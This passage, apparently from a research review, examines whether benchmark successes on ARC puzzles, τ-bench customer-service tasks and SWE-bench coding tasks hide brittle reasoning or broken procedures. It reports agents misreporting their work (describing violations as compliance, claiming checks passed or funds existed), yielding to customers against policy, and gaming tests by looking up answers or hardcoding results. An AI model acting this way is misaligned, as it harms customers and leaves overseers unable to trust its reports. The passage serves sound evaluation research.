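The models' rules were better than their grids suggested. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of items, Gemini for 23.5% and Claude for 14.4%. When Gemini had the intended rule, it produced the right grid only about one time in five. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or matched colours to the wrong digits. Visual errors of this kind appeared in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Python raised o3's score from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to read the picture.

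*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment that supports this explanation. Models did significantly better when a separate first stage turned the images into written descriptions than when they worked from the images in one step. A developer who saw only the low score might try to improve the model's reasoning when the more urgent problem was its perception of the images. But even o3 missed the intended rule on most of the image items, so poor perception is unlikely to be the only cause.

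### Newer models and ten test grids

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator for puzzles on the same 16 ideas and used it to make 1,600 new ones. Each has three demonstrations and ten test grids. The extra grids make it harder to succeed through a coincidence of colour or layout.

The best open model that Mondorf and colleagues tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It scored 86.7% on the original ConceptARC. They judged the new puzzles to be no harder than the originals, but the originals have been public since 2023, so the model may have seen them in training.

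A model using a shortcut would solve only some of a puzzle's grids, but there are other explanations for this pattern. A model that always found the right rule and applied it correctly 95% of the time would complete all ten grids in only about 60% of puzzles. The tested model also answered each grid separately, so it could have used a different rule each time. Mondorf and colleagues did not grade stated rules, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

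They did test the shortcut explanation on VARC, a small network trained from scratch on the puzzles. VARC solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles with three examples per puzzle, and in 58.3% with 24. More examples rule out more accidental patterns, so the improvement fits the idea that VARC had learned shortcuts, but eight times as much training data would probably help any network.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for rules that could explain wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. An AI model made small edits to a correct program for each puzzle, and the researchers kept any edited program that reproduced the wrong grid exactly. They could explain about half of the errors made by people, and about half of those made by Qwen3.5-27B. In one puzzle, the solver had to find the shape that differed from the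 others and colour it red. The most common human mistake was to colour the rightmost shape, which fits the first two demonstrations but not the third.

Rules that fitted every demonstration but failed the test made up only 1.7% of the explained human errors and 6.7% of Qwen's. In the ConceptARC study, 52% of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. The models and puzzles differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the method behind the lower figures, which searches only for programs close to the intended one. A rule about the second-smallest colour code is very different from "take the middle", so that search would probably miss it.

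### Writing the rule as a program

A rule in plain English is hard to test on hundreds of grids, so Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, had newer models write their rule for each puzzle in Python. They ran each program on the original examples, plus about 250 stored ones and 50 fresh ones. They used the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, which some of the models had probably seen, and 50 new puzzles of their own.

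| Model (low reasoning effort) | Right test grid, ARC-AGI-1 | Working program, ARC-AGI-1 | Right test grid, new puzzles | Working program, new puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 45.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 64.0% | 25.0% |

On the new puzzles, these models produced a correct test grid at least twice as often as they wrote a program that worked in general. Faulty code explains little of this gap, since about 85% of the failed programs ran and returned a wrong grid. But the models wrote the programs and solved the test grids in separate sessions, so a wrong program doesn't prove that the model used a wrong rule to get the correct grid.

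The results also depend on which fresh inputs are used. When the researchers used a broader set of ARC-AGI-1 examples, the share of working programs fell to about 3%. In one puzzle, every demonstration was three cells wide, but the broader set included wider grids that had to be divided into three regions. Nobody could have inferred that from the demonstrations, so failing those examples is not a sign of brittle reasoning.

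*PotARCin* also contains some direct evidence of rules that fail on new inputs. The models did other exercises with each puzzle, such as judging whether a new pair of grids followed the rule or inventing a pair of their own. On ARC-AGI-1, Beger and colleagues found 1,832 cases across five models where a model got one of these exercises wrong even though its program fitted all the original examples, including the test grid. In 21% of these cases, about 387, the program was consistent with the mistake, so the model had written a rule that fitted the original examples but departed from the intended rule on another input.

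The models invented some of those inputs themselves, and the intended rule may never have been meant to cover them. When the models judged pairs that the benchmark supplied, they made 1,061 mistakes. The program gave the same wrong answer in only 57 of those cases and the right answer in the other 1,004. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with those 1,004 programs, even though the model failed.

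## Customer-service agents whose successes hid broken procedures

A customer-service agent is given a written procedure, unlike a puzzle solver, which has to infer the rule of the puzzle. A reviewer can therefore compare each step of a run with the procedure without first working out what rule the agent inferred.

The standard test for such agents is τ-bench. The company Sierra launched it in June 2024 and announced the current version in *𝜏³-Bench* in 2026. The agent plays a representative of an airline or an online shop. It gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. Another language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. In one script, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles or, if that is impossible, to cancel and rebook. The customer has a basic economy ticket, which the airline doesn't modify and cancels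 only within 24 hours of booking. The customer booked 21 hours ago, so the agent may cancel the ticket.

An agent passes if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer any facts the task requires. The test checks the database by replaying a correct list of actions on a fresh copy and comparing the two final states. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses the 50 airline tasks and this scoring rule, has an LLM judge grade how well the agent followed the policy, but gives that grade zero weight. So an agent could pass by cancelling the San Francisco customer's ticket without ever looking at the booking time, even though the same cancellation four hours later would break the airline's rule.

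τ-bench also introduced pass^k, the chance of *k* successes in a row. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The overall score is the average over all tasks. With 6 successes in 8 runs, there are 70 ways to choose four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising the success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32, but with so few runs that method overestimates reliability on average.

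### Log analysis

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should read the records of runs as well as score them. They define log analysis as systematically tracking and analysing an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a benchmark evaluation. The outputs include the grading, so a complete log also shows what the grader saw and the reasons for its decision.

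They recommend four principles. An evaluator should first choose whether to check that a score reflects the agent's ability, that this ability will carry over to real use, or that the agent did nothing dangerous. This choice determines the standard of proof. An evaluator searching for deleted databases wants to miss as few as possible and can discard false alarms by hand, while one estimating how much a habit affects success has to worry about both missed cases and false alarms.

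The log must also contain everything needed to answer the reviewer's question. A reviewer can't tell whether an agent cheated without seeing all the instructions it received, and the ARC-AGI-3 replays misled viewers because they didn't show what the harness had withheld from the model.

The evaluator then writes a rubric, a plain-language procedure for deciding whether a log shows the behaviour in question, and compares the resulting labels with human ones, preferably on logs that were not used to write the rubric.

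The last principle is to measure how the labels relate to success and failure. If nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway, it can't have raised the score much. Kirgis and colleagues warn against claiming, without an experiment, that a behaviour causes failure, and their warning applies to most claims about brittle reasoning.

### Faults in half the airline tasks

To find out whether the test underestimated the agents, they tried this on runs of the 50 airline tasks by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They began with tasks that agents passed in fewer than 5% of runs and tasks where stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, since a fault in the task could explain either pattern.

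The researchers built a rubric from what they saw in those logs. A reviewer using it confirms that the run failed, then checks whether the agent broke the written policy or disregarded the customer's request. If the agent did neither, the reviewer looks for a fault in the task, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy or the database, or a request with several reasonable readings. Two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric, and the researchers then checked each task by hand.

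They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a ticket that didn't qualify. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, including a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price. When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

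These two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Agents almost never passed them reliably, and this counted against them in the score. In this case, the logs showed that acceptable work had been scored as a failure, which is the opposite of brittle reasoning being scored as a success.

Without the human check, relying on GPT-5, which flagged 35 tasks, would have meant discarding 12 sound ones, and relying on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which flagged 33, would have meant discarding 9. Human reviewers also disagreed on some tasks. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24, and its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50. The rubric applied only to failed runs, so reviewers couldn't use it to find tasks that rewarded bad work, and the corrected 40.0% could still be too high.

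### Customers who keep asking

Kirgis and colleagues next asked whether a good score meant that an agent could do the job. Real customers try to talk representatives into exceptions, and in 13 of the 25 sound tasks the simulated customer is scripted to do the same. An LLM judge looked for runs in which the agent gave in. Under the rubric, a run counted only if a clear policy ruled out the request, the customer pressed for it anyway, and the agent then broke the policy to satisfy the customer.

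GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. This is the most striking pair in the study rather than a typical one, and both models are old. The published comparison with human labels covers the rubric for faulty tasks, not the one used for this result.

An improper refund changes the database, so the outcome score would normally already count these runs as failures. The logs also show why the agent failed and how often. The pass^5 score may not show how often, because an agent that gives in once in five attempts can lose as much credit as one that gives in every time.

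The result matters if the share of persistent customers grows, because an agent that often gives in will then do worse. Kirgis and colleagues expect more of these customers in real use than in the test. But such customers already appear in 13 of the 25 sound tasks, and it isn't obvious that more than half of an airline's callers demand something against the rules. A better reason to worry would be that real callers may be more persuasive than a scripted one. The study reanalysed existing runs and did not try the agents on new customers.

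### Comparing what the agent read, said and did

Procedure-Aware Evaluation is a method for finding broken procedures in runs that passed. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) developed it at Amadeus, a travel technology company, and describe it in *Beyond Task Completion*. They divide an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and talking to the customer, then check four kinds of consistency. Suppose a customer wants to move a 200-dollar flight to another day, and the policy sets a 50-dollar fee and requires the customer's consent.

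| Check | What the reviewer compares | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data faithfulness | The agent's statements with the tool results | The agent tells the customer that the fare was 150 dollars |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent's statements about the rules with the policy | The agent tells the customer that the change is free |
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the policy | The agent changes the flight without asking for consent |
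| Execution consistency | The agent's claims about its actions with the actions it took | The agent reports the change but never makes it |

Two other checks are whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered direct questions. Cao and colleagues call a success "corrupt" if the run fails any of the six checks.

GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted the airline and retail tasks, with four runs per task. GPT-5 also served as the judge. Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain.

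| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate with all six checks passed | Share of successes that were corrupt | pass^4 | pass^4 with all six checks passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
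| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi on the retail tasks but fell behind once the checks counted toward the score. A shop that chose between them on success rate alone would have picked Mistral, which misinformed customers more than Kimi did.

In one successful run, Mistral quoted a customer 69 dollars for an upgrade without looking up the new fare. The customer agreed, and the system charged 209 dollars. The final database was correct because the upgrade was the one the task required.

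In another successful run, Kimi told a customer that a flight left at 5:00 PM when the tool result gave 23:00. According to Cao and colleagues, Kimi had converted the time correctly in its reasoning text but then wrote the wrong time in its message. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed the error and approved the run.

### How far to trust the 27–78%

A single LLM judge, GPT-5, produced these percentages. It was also one of the agents under test and came out best, which may have been partly because it was lenient towards its own kind of mistake. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. Removing the false alarms lowers the airline figures only slightly, to about 25% for GPT-5, 36% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral. But reviewing flagged runs doesn't show how many violations the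 judge missed, and they didn't review the retail runs as thoroughly.

The reviewers were not always consistent either. In a GPT-5 run, they said the agent was right to refuse to add insurance after booking. In a Mistral run of the same task, they counted the statement that insurance is available only at booking as a false claim about the policy. The Mistral run had other violations, so the inconsistency doesn't change the total, but it suggests that some of the confirmed errors are debatable.

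Ambiguous policies add more doubt. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026), a follow-up on the same three models, found seven airline tasks where the policy allows more than one defensible action. Only nine of GPT-5's 120 successes were on those tasks. Even if the judge had marked all nine as corrupt, excluding them would still leave 23 corrupt successes out of 111, or 21%.

The other faulty tasks are harder to correct for. Sierra revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks in the current version of the test, and nobody has published the share of successes that are corrupt for the revised set. Most of the known faults made good runs fail, so they probably prevented more valid successes than they added corrupt ones. Some faults let bad runs pass. In one GPT-5 run, the simulated customer agreed to a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to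 make the booking. The run passed because the answer key specified no changes to the database.

The percentages also give every violation equal weight. One error attributed to Kimi was telling a customer that basic economy can't be modified, without adding that the cabin can be changed. The policy itself contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The omission could inconvenience a customer, but it is much less serious than charging someone three times the agreed price.

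The follow-up weakens one of the original paper's main examples. A customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and asked for compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when handing the case to a human. Cao and colleagues warned that the human would compensate an ineligible customer. Cao later pointed out that the customer was flying business class, which is enough to meet the eligibility rule. GPT-5 passed on a false statement, but the error might not have cost the airline anything.

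There is good evidence that the agents broke at least one requirement in many of their successes, including a fifth or more of GPT-5's on the airline tasks. It doesn't show how many of those successes would have harmed a customer or the airline.

### Broken rules and brittle reasoning

A corrupt success is not necessarily a sign of brittle reasoning. An agent that overcharges customers, for example, is already doing harm, and reviewers can see this without changing the inputs. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method audits behaviour and can't detect flawed reasoning that leads to correct behaviour. Still, some of the runs they describe do involve brittle reasoning, which can be seen from the agent's actions alone.

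In one of them, a customer asked Kimi to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. Kimi opened three of the customer's five reservations, but not the correct one. It mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the one the customer meant, and transferred the customer to a human because part of that trip was already over. The run still passed because the policy didn't allow the requested cancellation, so the database was supposed to stay the same. If the ticket had qualified for cancellation, the same mistake would have left the customer without a refund.

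This kind of luck is possible throughout τ-bench. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that each task in the benchmark's newer version requires the agent either to refuse something or to make a correct change. An agent can pass many refusal tasks by doing nothing, whatever its reason.

The surrounding software can also hide an agent's mistake. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of a second AI model that checks an agent's actions before they happen, describes an agent that tried to pay a $192 fare difference with a gift card. The agent claimed that the card had enough money, and the checker accepted this claim. The airline's system rejected the payment, the database stayed the same, and the task received full marks in all four runs. A payment system that didn't check the balance would have let the payment through.

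Newer models skip checks too. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow a long policy document, reports runs where the agent omitted a required check and acted as if it had passed. That agent could still act correctly whenever the check would have passed. In other runs, the agent carried out the check and then acted against the result, which would be wrong whatever the result was. Some models, including GPT-5.5 and a Gemini model, described their violations as compliance, and *HANDBOOK.md* describes the agent's own report as the least reliable part of the record.

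None of these studies changed a case to see whether a flagged agent would then fail. The persuasion test comes closest, since it shows which agents would do worse with a different mix of customers. A little evidence also suggests that a flaw in one trace can predict the same flaw on another task. In two tasks, Kimi offered to put a refund on a travel certificate, the system rejected it, and Kimi then used a gift card without asking the customer again. But both runs passed, so the repetition doesn't show that the habit leads to failure.

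A direct experiment would be easy to set up because the customers and the database are simulated. For each passing run in which the agent skipped a check, a researcher could change only the fact the check would have revealed and run the task again. In the San Francisco case, that means moving the booking time back by four hours. Comparing the failure rate with that of agents that did check would show how well the reviewer's warning predicts failure.

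### "A win is a win"

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is meant to predict what an agent will do later, so an evaluator needs to know whether a success would survive a small change in the model, the software around it or the environment. They argue that this requires studying patterns of behaviour across many runs. Some people would object that only outcomes matter, because an agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has still shown that it can succeed, and separate tests can look for dangerous behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this objection confuses a test with real use.

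The reply is convincing about what a test is for, but it depends on log reading improving the prediction, which the airline study doesn't measure. A defender of outcome-based testing could also argue that many of the corrupt successes were bad outcomes that the test failed to record. The customer who agreed to pay 69 dollars and paid 209 had a bad outcome by any ordinary standard. A test with a fuller definition of success would have caught that case without anyone judging the agent's reasoning, but it would have missed Kimi's lucky refusal.

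Kirgis and colleagues think benchmark designers can't anticipate every trick that a capable agent will find. This is their answer to another objection, that evaluators should just build better benchmarks. They accept that a perfectly designed test would reduce the need for log analysis.

Log findings in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) support them. The project ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks and used an AI tool to search the logs from four of them. Some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the research. Others wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests, or booked flights with the wrong credit card. The search also showed that a ready-made agent from τ-bench's official code had real test tasks among its worked examples. The team found this only after paying for the runs, and removed that agent's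 scores in December 2025, according to the project's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*.

Cao's follow-up also gives the objection some support. It identified 17 ambiguities in the text of the airline and retail policies before anyone looked at a run, so careful reading could have prevented much of the trouble. The traces then helped show which ambiguities mattered, confirming that five had affected scores.

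Fixing tasks one at a time may not be enough. The airline's policy forbids changing a basic economy flight but allows the customer to upgrade the cabin, and it doesn't specify whether an upgraded ticket can then be changed. Cao found that Sierra had dealt with this gap by rewriting the customers' scripts. In one task the customer now requests the upgrade and then the change, and in another the customer refuses to upgrade. The policy's wording has not changed, so the next task that involves this rule could have the same problem.

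Better tools can make the agent's procedure matter less. The retail policy has two ambiguities, but neither affected any task, because the shop's software rejects the actions that would exploit them. The airline's software leaves the agent to check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation. Moving such a check into the software protects the company even if the agent never makes it. Cao suspects that this gets harder as policies become more complex, though a comparison of one airline with one shop can't establish that.

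## Coding agents that passed tests by trial and error

Coding agents seldom have a written procedure like the airline's, and a programmer can usually find the same bug in several reasonable ways. A reviewer judging how an agent worked therefore needs another standard, such as a comparison with other successful runs on the same task.

The best-known test of coding agents, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, each task starts from a problem that the project's developers have already fixed. The agent gets the description of the problem and the old code, and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The benchmark's software then runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second checks that the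 patch hasn't broken anything else. An agent passes the task if its patch passes both groups.

Professional developers screened the tasks, mainly for vague descriptions and tests that would reject a correct fix. They could report tests that were too easy to pass only in an optional comment field. Weak tests had been a serious problem in the original SWE-bench. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) cites two audits in which success rates fell by more than half once the auditors excluded leaked solutions and weak tests.

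Even good tests check only the final code. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong et al., 2026) describes two agents that passed the same task. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, took 10 steps with no failed actions, while OpenCode, running GLM-5, took 49 steps with repeated failures.

The patch may also come from memory, because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) discusses a task whose tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of the software introduced it. As with Gemini and the ARC colours, the trace showed that the model was using outside knowledge. OpenAI no longer reports results on the benchmark.

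### How AgentLens scores a run

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-supported project first released in May, tried to measure without an LLM judge how well an agent worked. The researchers collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They had enough successful runs to build a standard of comparison for 47 of the tasks. Those tasks accounted for 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

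AgentLens first labels every action as exploration (looking for the problem), implementation (changing the code), verification (checking the change) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what came before, so opening a file is exploration at the start of a run but may be verification if the agent has just edited that file.

To check AgentLens's labels, five software engineers and two LLMs labelled 200 actions. They reached a consensus on 192 (96%), with a Fleiss' kappa (like Cohen's kappa, but for more than two labellers) of 0.933. AgentLens gave the consensus label to 93.8% of those 192 actions. Most of its errors were other actions mislabelled as verification. The published precision and recall figures imply that it labelled about 63 actions as verification, while the human and LLM labellers counted 55, so it may give agents slightly too much credit for checking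 their work.

AgentLens then merges five passing runs of a task into one graph of known-good routes. It treats two actions as the same if, for example, they read overlapping lines of the same file. The graph has a single path where the five runs did the same thing and branches where they did not. A new run gets four marks, each out of 100:

- Alignment is how closely the run follows the best-matching route in the graph, taking account of order.
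- Coverage is the share of the graph's actions that appear anywhere in the run.
- Coherence is high if the agent moves forward from one kind of work to the next, and low if it keeps going back or blindly repeats an action.
- Timing compares the mix of labels in the first, middle and last third of the run with the mix in the graph.

Coherence, for instance, is 100 × *F* / (*F* + *B*) × (1 − *r* / *T*), where *F* is the number of forward moves between kinds of work, *B* the number of backward moves, *r* the number of blind retries and *T* the total number of transitions. A run with 6 forward moves, 2 backward moves, 4 transitions that stay within the same kind of work, and 4 blind retries scores 100 × 6/8 × (1 − 4/12), or 50 out of 100.

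The combined score is

*f* = 0.20 × alignment + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × timing.

Suppose that run also scores 27 for alignment, 20 for coverage and 38 for timing, which are Sahoo and colleagues' example scores for chaotic work. An orderly run might get their example scores for good work.

| Mark | Weight | Orderly run | Chaotic run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | 0.20 | 86 | 27 |
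| Coverage | 0.15 | 80 | 20 |
| Coherence | 0.30 | 100 | 50 |
| Timing | 0.35 | 92 | 38 |
| Combined score *f* | | 91.4 | 36.7 |

AgentLens uses the weights that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot set of 278 runs on other data. It sorts passing runs into tiers using a second quality score, which also includes ten points for passing.

### Ideal, Solid and Lucky runs

Of the 1,136 passing runs, AgentLens classified 229 (20.2%) as Ideal, 785 (69.1%) as Solid and 122 (10.7%) as Lucky. The share of Lucky Passes varied widely between models, all of which are well behind today's leading models.

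| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality of passing runs | Share of passes that were Lucky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
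| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

GPT-4o is the only model that moves five places. It failed nearly two-thirds of its runs, so its high rank means only that it worked tidily when it succeeded. The order of the models is the same on the 22 tasks that all eight solved at least once, so GPT-4o's high rank isn't explained by its passing only the easy tasks.

Fixed rules then sort the Lucky Passes into five kinds.

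| Kind of Lucky Pass | Number | What the agent did | Average length in actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a quick fix and never checked it | 3.2 |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Retried or went in circles until something worked | 35.6 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Made what appears to be a partial fix, which the tests accepted | 12.1 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Kept looking around for far longer than necessary | 50.4 |
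| Divergent but valid | 15 | Took a sound route that the graph did not contain | 15.5 |

Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified passes, and GPT-4.1 produced all five cases of excessive exploration. In one of those five, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix and ran the relevant tests successfully at step 43, then spent another 57 steps reading the same directories.

Only the 42 brute-force passes fit the description "trial and error", and they make up 3.7% of all passing runs.

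### What the Lucky label measures

Sahoo and colleagues count a passing run as a Lucky Pass if its quality score is below 46.4, the cutoff that best separated passes from failures in the pilot set. A Lucky Pass is therefore a passing run that scores like a typical failure. Any score that separates the two groups imperfectly will put some passes below the cutoff, even if all of those agents worked soundly. The 10.7% partly reflects this overlap, so it isn't a direct estimate of how often agents pass by luck.

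The combined scores of passing and failing runs overlap considerably. Given one passing and one failing run chosen at random, the combined score ranks the passing run higher 76.6% of the time (an AUROC of 0.766, where 0.5 is chance). It classifies 72.0% of runs correctly, compared with 62.6% for guessing that every run passed. A simpler method, which compares each run with its closest match among known runs, did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.805, but it doesn't show where in the graph a run went wrong.

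The high agreement figures don't show whether the tiers are right either. The engineers judged whether single actions were exploration or verification, not whether whole runs were lucky. Software assigned all five kinds without human labels.

A sound but unusual route can also score badly. AgentLens reduces this risk by giving coherence and timing 65% of the weight. About 53% of passing runs were orderly but took an uncommon route, and it generally rated these Solid. AgentLens reports that it still misjudged 15 divergent-but-valid passes, and excluding them lowers the Lucky rate to 9.4%. The same problem could affect the 41 incomplete implementations. These runs covered only 16.7% of the known-good actions on average, but low coverage doesn't prove that a patch is incomplete. Running extra tests on the 41 patches would check this more directly.

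The waste figures count against the idea that Lucky runs are more chaotic than Ideal ones. AgentLens found regression loops, in which the agent returns to an earlier kind of work, in 47.6% of Ideal runs and 18.0% of Lucky ones. Blind retries were also slightly more common in Ideal runs. Ideal runs are longer and more thorough, which gives them more room for both. Lucky runs were more wasteful only in the length of their blind retries, which wasted 11.4 steps each, compared with 2.7 in Ideal runs.

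AgentLens lists missing verification as a fault in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, but 65 of the 122 contain at least some verification, so the label doesn't always mean that the agent verified nothing.

One task from the Requests project accounts for 16 Lucky Passes, more than any other. In its Ideal run, GPT-4o found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes. In a Lucky run, Opus 4.6 made an edit and stopped without checking it. In the published descriptions of two other Lucky runs, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-4.1 never edited the project's source code. GPT-5.3-Codex only wrote a script to reproduce the bug.

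Those two runs should have failed, because SWE-bench includes tests that fail on the unedited code. Either the records omit an edit, or the tests passed without one. In the second case, the runs resemble the airline refusal tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, and are better evidence of a broken test than of an agent working badly.

### Would a Lucky agent fail later?

Sahoo and colleagues call the behaviour behind these passes brittle, but they did not change the tasks and rerun the agents to test this. The link between a Lucky Pass and later failure is therefore an assumption, and it is more plausible for some kinds of Lucky Pass than for others.

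Trial and error can be a robust method if tests are quick to run. An agent that edits the code, runs a test and tries again after a failure is responding to the input it has, and the same loop should work on the next bug. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) reports that two agents solved 8.0% and 9.4% more problems, in fewer steps, when given a small set of relevant existing tests. The method should fail when tests are slow, missing or misleading. An experiment could remove the tests and measure whether agents that rely on trial and error lose more performance than the others.

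Some runs that AgentLens labels as brute force also look fairly sensible. GPT-5.2-Codex began a task on the plotting library Matplotlib by searching the wrong directory. It then found the right file, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, made a single edit, ran the script again, and tested some edge cases. AgentLens counted 12 of its 18 steps as wasted. The agent was inefficient, but nothing in that description suggests it would fail on a similar bug.

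Skipping verification is more worrying, since an agent that never checks its work can't catch a wrong first guess, but the evidence here is also mixed. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs by six models and found that GPT-5.2 rarely wrote new test files but solved nearly as many tasks as the best model. However, GPT-5.2 may have verified its fixes without writing new test files.

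Sahoo and colleagues attribute the minimal passes to overconfidence, but Opus 4.6 may instead have memorized some of the fixes. OpenAI got the model's predecessor, Opus 4.5, to reproduce the exact change for one of the tasks in the AgentLens set, including a comment in the code. A model that has memorized the fix has little need to explore or test, but relying on memory would not work on a private codebase. This is speculation about Opus 4.6, but the score can't rule out memorization, because a model could also remember the fix, explore and test as usual, and receive an Ideal rating.

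An incomplete fix comes closest to the definition of brittle reasoning, because it works on the tested inputs and fails on others. Moving to a newer benchmark does not remove the problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for an older benchmark. Engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken in some way and withdrew its recommendation. An incomplete fix is a fault in one piece of code, however, and it takes more evidence to show that the agent would make the same mistake on another task.

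The released AgentLens data could provide some of that evidence without any new runs. It has nearly five runs per model per task on average, so a researcher could check whether a model with a Lucky Pass on a task fails its other attempts more often than a model with a Solid one. The closest published result is discouraging, because the average quality of passing runs did not correlate with how often agents failed the task across the 47 tasks (r = 0.00).

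Shu and colleagues did find a connection with difficulty, using different measures on 2,500 runs. Bad patterns such as repeated searches were mainly a sign that a task was hard, and the researchers do not claim that these patterns caused any particular failure. A reviewer who sees an agent repeating searches may therefore be learning mostly about the task.

There is better evidence that the quality of a run matters for training. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored passing runs with another automatic measure, which gives higher scores when the agent narrows its search and changes approach after an error. They trained copies of one model on 1,024 of these runs, chosen for high scores, for low scores or at random. The copy trained on high-scoring runs did best on SWE-bench Verified. Disorderly passing runs therefore seem to be worse training data, although the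 agents that produced them might still succeed on the next task.

### What the maintainers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the projects' maintainers would reject about half of the passing solutions. This appears to show a much larger problem. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know which patches came from an AI.

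METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. After the adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests.

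The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. The first two are faults the tests missed, and they could cause failures on other inputs. But maintainers can reject poor code, such as code that is wordy or ignores the project's conventions, even if it always works, so the rejection rate overstates the share of patches that would fail. METR also cautions that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer normally would, and suggests that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

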